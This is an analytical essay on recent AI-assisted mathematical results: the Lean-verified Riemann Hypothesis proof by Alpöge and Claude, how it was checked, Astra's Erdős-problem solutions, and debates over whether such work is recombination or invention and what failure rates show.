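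The number of manuscripts formally checked is unconfirmed. OpenAI supplied Lean proofs for many, but not all, of the manuscripts. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) reports downloading every Lean proof in the release and checking that each was internally consistent, but he does not give a count. His check also doesn't establish that each Lean statement matches the problem in its manuscript.

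### What has been verified about the Riemann Hypothesis

The zeros of the zeta function (the inputs at which it equals zero) are closely tied to the distribution of the prime numbers. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that every zero outside one well-understood family has a real part of exactly ½. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he and Claude had proved this, and linked to a proof of about 17 million lines in Lean.

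The proof has passed an unusually thorough check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the next day, certifies both the statement and the proof as correct. It rests on four findings:

1. Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean, already contained a statement of the Riemann Hypothesis, which experts had vetted.
2. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors.
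3. Two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly Mathlib's statement.
4. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

The third finding matters because Lean would also accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. Using several checkers guards against faults in any one of them, a real concern that year because AI models had become very good at finding such faults. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) describes writing one of the checkers, con-leche, to address this concern. It comes with a formal proof that it cannot accept a false proof.

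Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a separate record of his checks. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so it does not assume the result it is meant to prove. His checks also cover a generalised version of the hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, but not for wider families. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026) reports that some of his additional runs were unfinished on 22 November, but that the completed ones had found no errors. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the checks and also found no errors, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026).

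Alpöge admits that he has not mastered the parts of the proof that Claude worked out, and Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician whom McBurnett quotes, said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Mowshowitz (2026) treats the result as settled in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, and later reported that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the proof to 76,000 lines. The shorter version would be much easier to study, though still far longer than an ordinary paper.

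### One proof, step by step

Astra's proof of Erdős problem 548 is short enough that readers can see which of its ideas were familiar. The problem is about graphs, which are networks of points joined by lines. A tree is a connected graph with no closed loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 lines contains every tree with k points.

Suppose there are ten guests at a party, and a line joins any two who know each other. For trees with four points, the threshold is (4 − 2) × 10/2 = 10 lines. With 11 lines, some guest must know at least three others, and there must be a chain of four guests in which each knows the next. Ten lines are not enough, because if the guests sit in a ring and know only their two neighbours, there are ten lines but nobody knows three people.

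Mathematicians already had an easy proof that twice as many lines are enough, and had proved the full conjecture in many special cases. Adamczewski and Bloom summarise Astra's argument, which goes as follows:

1. Put the n points in some order and mark a later point that has a line to the first one. Count all the ways of doing this.
2. Each point comes first in (n − 1)! of the orders, and the number of points one can then mark is the number of its lines. Every line has two ends, so a graph with m lines gives a total of 2m(n − 1)!.
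3. An argument by induction, which extends a result from smaller cases to larger ones, shows that this total is at most (k − 2)n! plus an extra number. The extra number counts the cases in which the points up to the marked one contain the tree, with its root at the first point.
4. If the graph does not contain the tree, the extra number is zero. Then 2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, so m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. Any graph with more lines must contain the tree.

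Induction, counting the same thing in two ways, and considering every possible order of the points are all standard techniques. Astra combined them, and the inequality in the third step appears to be new. It introduces no new kind of mathematical object, but nobody had found it in 64 years. This assessment is provisional, since Adamczewski and Bloom say mathematicians have not yet properly digested any of the five solutions. Bloom considers the proof of problem 571 the hardest of the five, and its relation to the large body of earlier work is still unclear.

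### Recombination and invention

In October, OpenAI announced a proof of a larger result, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which requires only that the real parts of the zeros stay below some fixed number less than 1. Human experts have also analyzed this proof, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* that the proof uses many things people had "toyed with" but had not put together, perhaps for lack of courage, foresight or mental capacity.

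Those who see only a difference in degree can reply, as one participant in the LessWrong discussion did, that people also make discoveries largely by combining published ideas. Riemann's zeta function, which mathematicians regard as a major new idea, could be described this way. Leonhard Euler had studied the same infinite sum for ordinary numbers more than a century earlier, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers, which were also already known.

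Critics can answer that combining known ideas and inventing a missing one are separate abilities. Howard already grants that models are good at the first, so the quasi-Riemann proof is not evidence against his view. Such evidence would have to come from a problem that needs more than combining known ideas, and many mathematicians thought the Riemann Hypothesis was one. Tao said in March 2026 that it almost certainly needed a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas (Understanding AI, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). In October he did not expect a solution before 2050 (The New Indian Express, *An AI-yo moment for mathematics*).

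Either the problem did need something of that sort, and Alpöge and Claude supplied it, or the experts were wrong about what it needed. The early evidence is mixed. According to the summary of Alpöge's note in HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026), the breakthrough came on 15 November from combining several mathematical methods. However, Keating thought at first glance that the proof looked completely different from the quasi-Riemann one. Tao's second possibility, a new connection, would also count as recombination if recombination is defined broadly, and as invention if it is defined narrowly. If critics count anything in the proof as recombination, their claim becomes untestable in the way described earlier.

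Tao later said that mathematicians had learned almost nothing from the proof. In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede (2026) argue that a real proof must give people insight and that this one doesn't. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) concludes instead that AI has overtaken people in perhaps the most difficult kind of human thinking. But a proof can contain a new idea that nobody has recognised yet, so the present lack of understanding doesn't show whether Claude invented anything.

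Blind refereeing would be a better way to judge novelty. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which 30 experts assessed the correctness and novelty of 39 proofs by four AI systems without knowing who had produced each one. If the organisers added proofs by people, they could compare how often referees found a new idea in the human and AI proofs.

Research also involves more than solving problems. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Daniel Litt, who often finds it much harder to discover the right intermediate statement than to prove it. Their test supplies the conjecture, so it does not measure the ability to choose a good question. But it requires some of the skill Litt describes, because a long proof needs intermediate statements that the problem does not provide, such as the inequality in the tree proof.

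### Search, checking and human direction

Lean checks proofs automatically, much as the interpreter let agents test their Brainfuck programs. This lets a model benefit from an occasional good idea among many bad ones. If an approach has a 1% chance of working and attempts are independent, 300 attempts give about a 95% chance that at least one works (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95). Without a checker, someone would have to find the correct proof among hundreds of plausible failures.

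A model must propose ideas good enough for the search to reach a proof within the budget. Search and checking alone are not enough, since the four models that solved no Erdős problems also had Lean. More computing can partly make up for weaker ideas, as the expensive solutions to problems 1 and 571 suggest. People also discard most of their ideas, but a mathematician cannot try hundreds of complete arguments in a day.

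The amount of human direction differed greatly between the results. Nobody guided Astra after it started on the Erdős problems. For the Riemann Hypothesis, Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including the length of a chain of transformations, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*. The mathematician Steven Strogatz compared Alpöge and Claude to a skilful jockey on a very fast horse, in a news report reproduced in Off the Kuff's *Has the Riemann Hypothesis been solved?*

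The Riemann proof is therefore evidence about what an expert and a model can do together. It can't show whether Claude would have chosen the same approach alone, or whether Alpöge could have finished without Claude. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster's September results on the equations of fluid flow relied on people in another way, by building on a programme that two other mathematicians had started, according to Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science.

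### Failure rates and the human comparison

A model that produces a verified solution to an open problem cannot have retrieved a stored answer. A system that only looked up the nearest known case, like the learner with a list of products, could not have written the tree proof. The results therefore count against the claim that models can do nothing beyond their training examples, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that models go beyond those examples only by combining material from them.

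These proofs do not show how much performance drops as problems become less familiar, because that requires knowing how often models fail, and companies usually announce only their successes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes OpenAI as saying that its ten August solutions cost roughly $2,000 in total to find, but Willison (2026) points out that the company did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. The Erdős test results do include failures, so Astra's 3% is a real success rate. But calculating retained performance would also require Astra's score on solved problems of similar difficulty that are missing from its training data.

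The evidence about people is weaker still. An open problem is one that people have failed to solve, so they score zero on a test made of open problems, however able they are. Choosing test images because a network misclassified them creates the same bias against the network. First Proof has the opposite bias, because its ten problems came from its contributors' unpublished research and the contributors had already solved all of them. At least one AI system received a passing grade on seven. Neither a test made of open problems nor First Proof shows how often a mathematician who takes on a new problem solves it.

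The closest thing to a human comparison on the Riemann Hypothesis is a proof by Alessandro Masullo, an independent mathematician in Rome, who worked on it for almost twelve years without AI. He released an incomplete 940-page draft on the same day as Alpöge's note. His former adviser, Brian Conrad of Stanford, called it credible and without major gaps, and said it takes a completely different approach. Alpöge and Claude needed about six weeks. If Masullo's proof holds up, it will show that a person could also solve the problem, though far more slowly. It would not give a human success rate, because nobody has counted the mathematicians who tried and gave up over 167 years.
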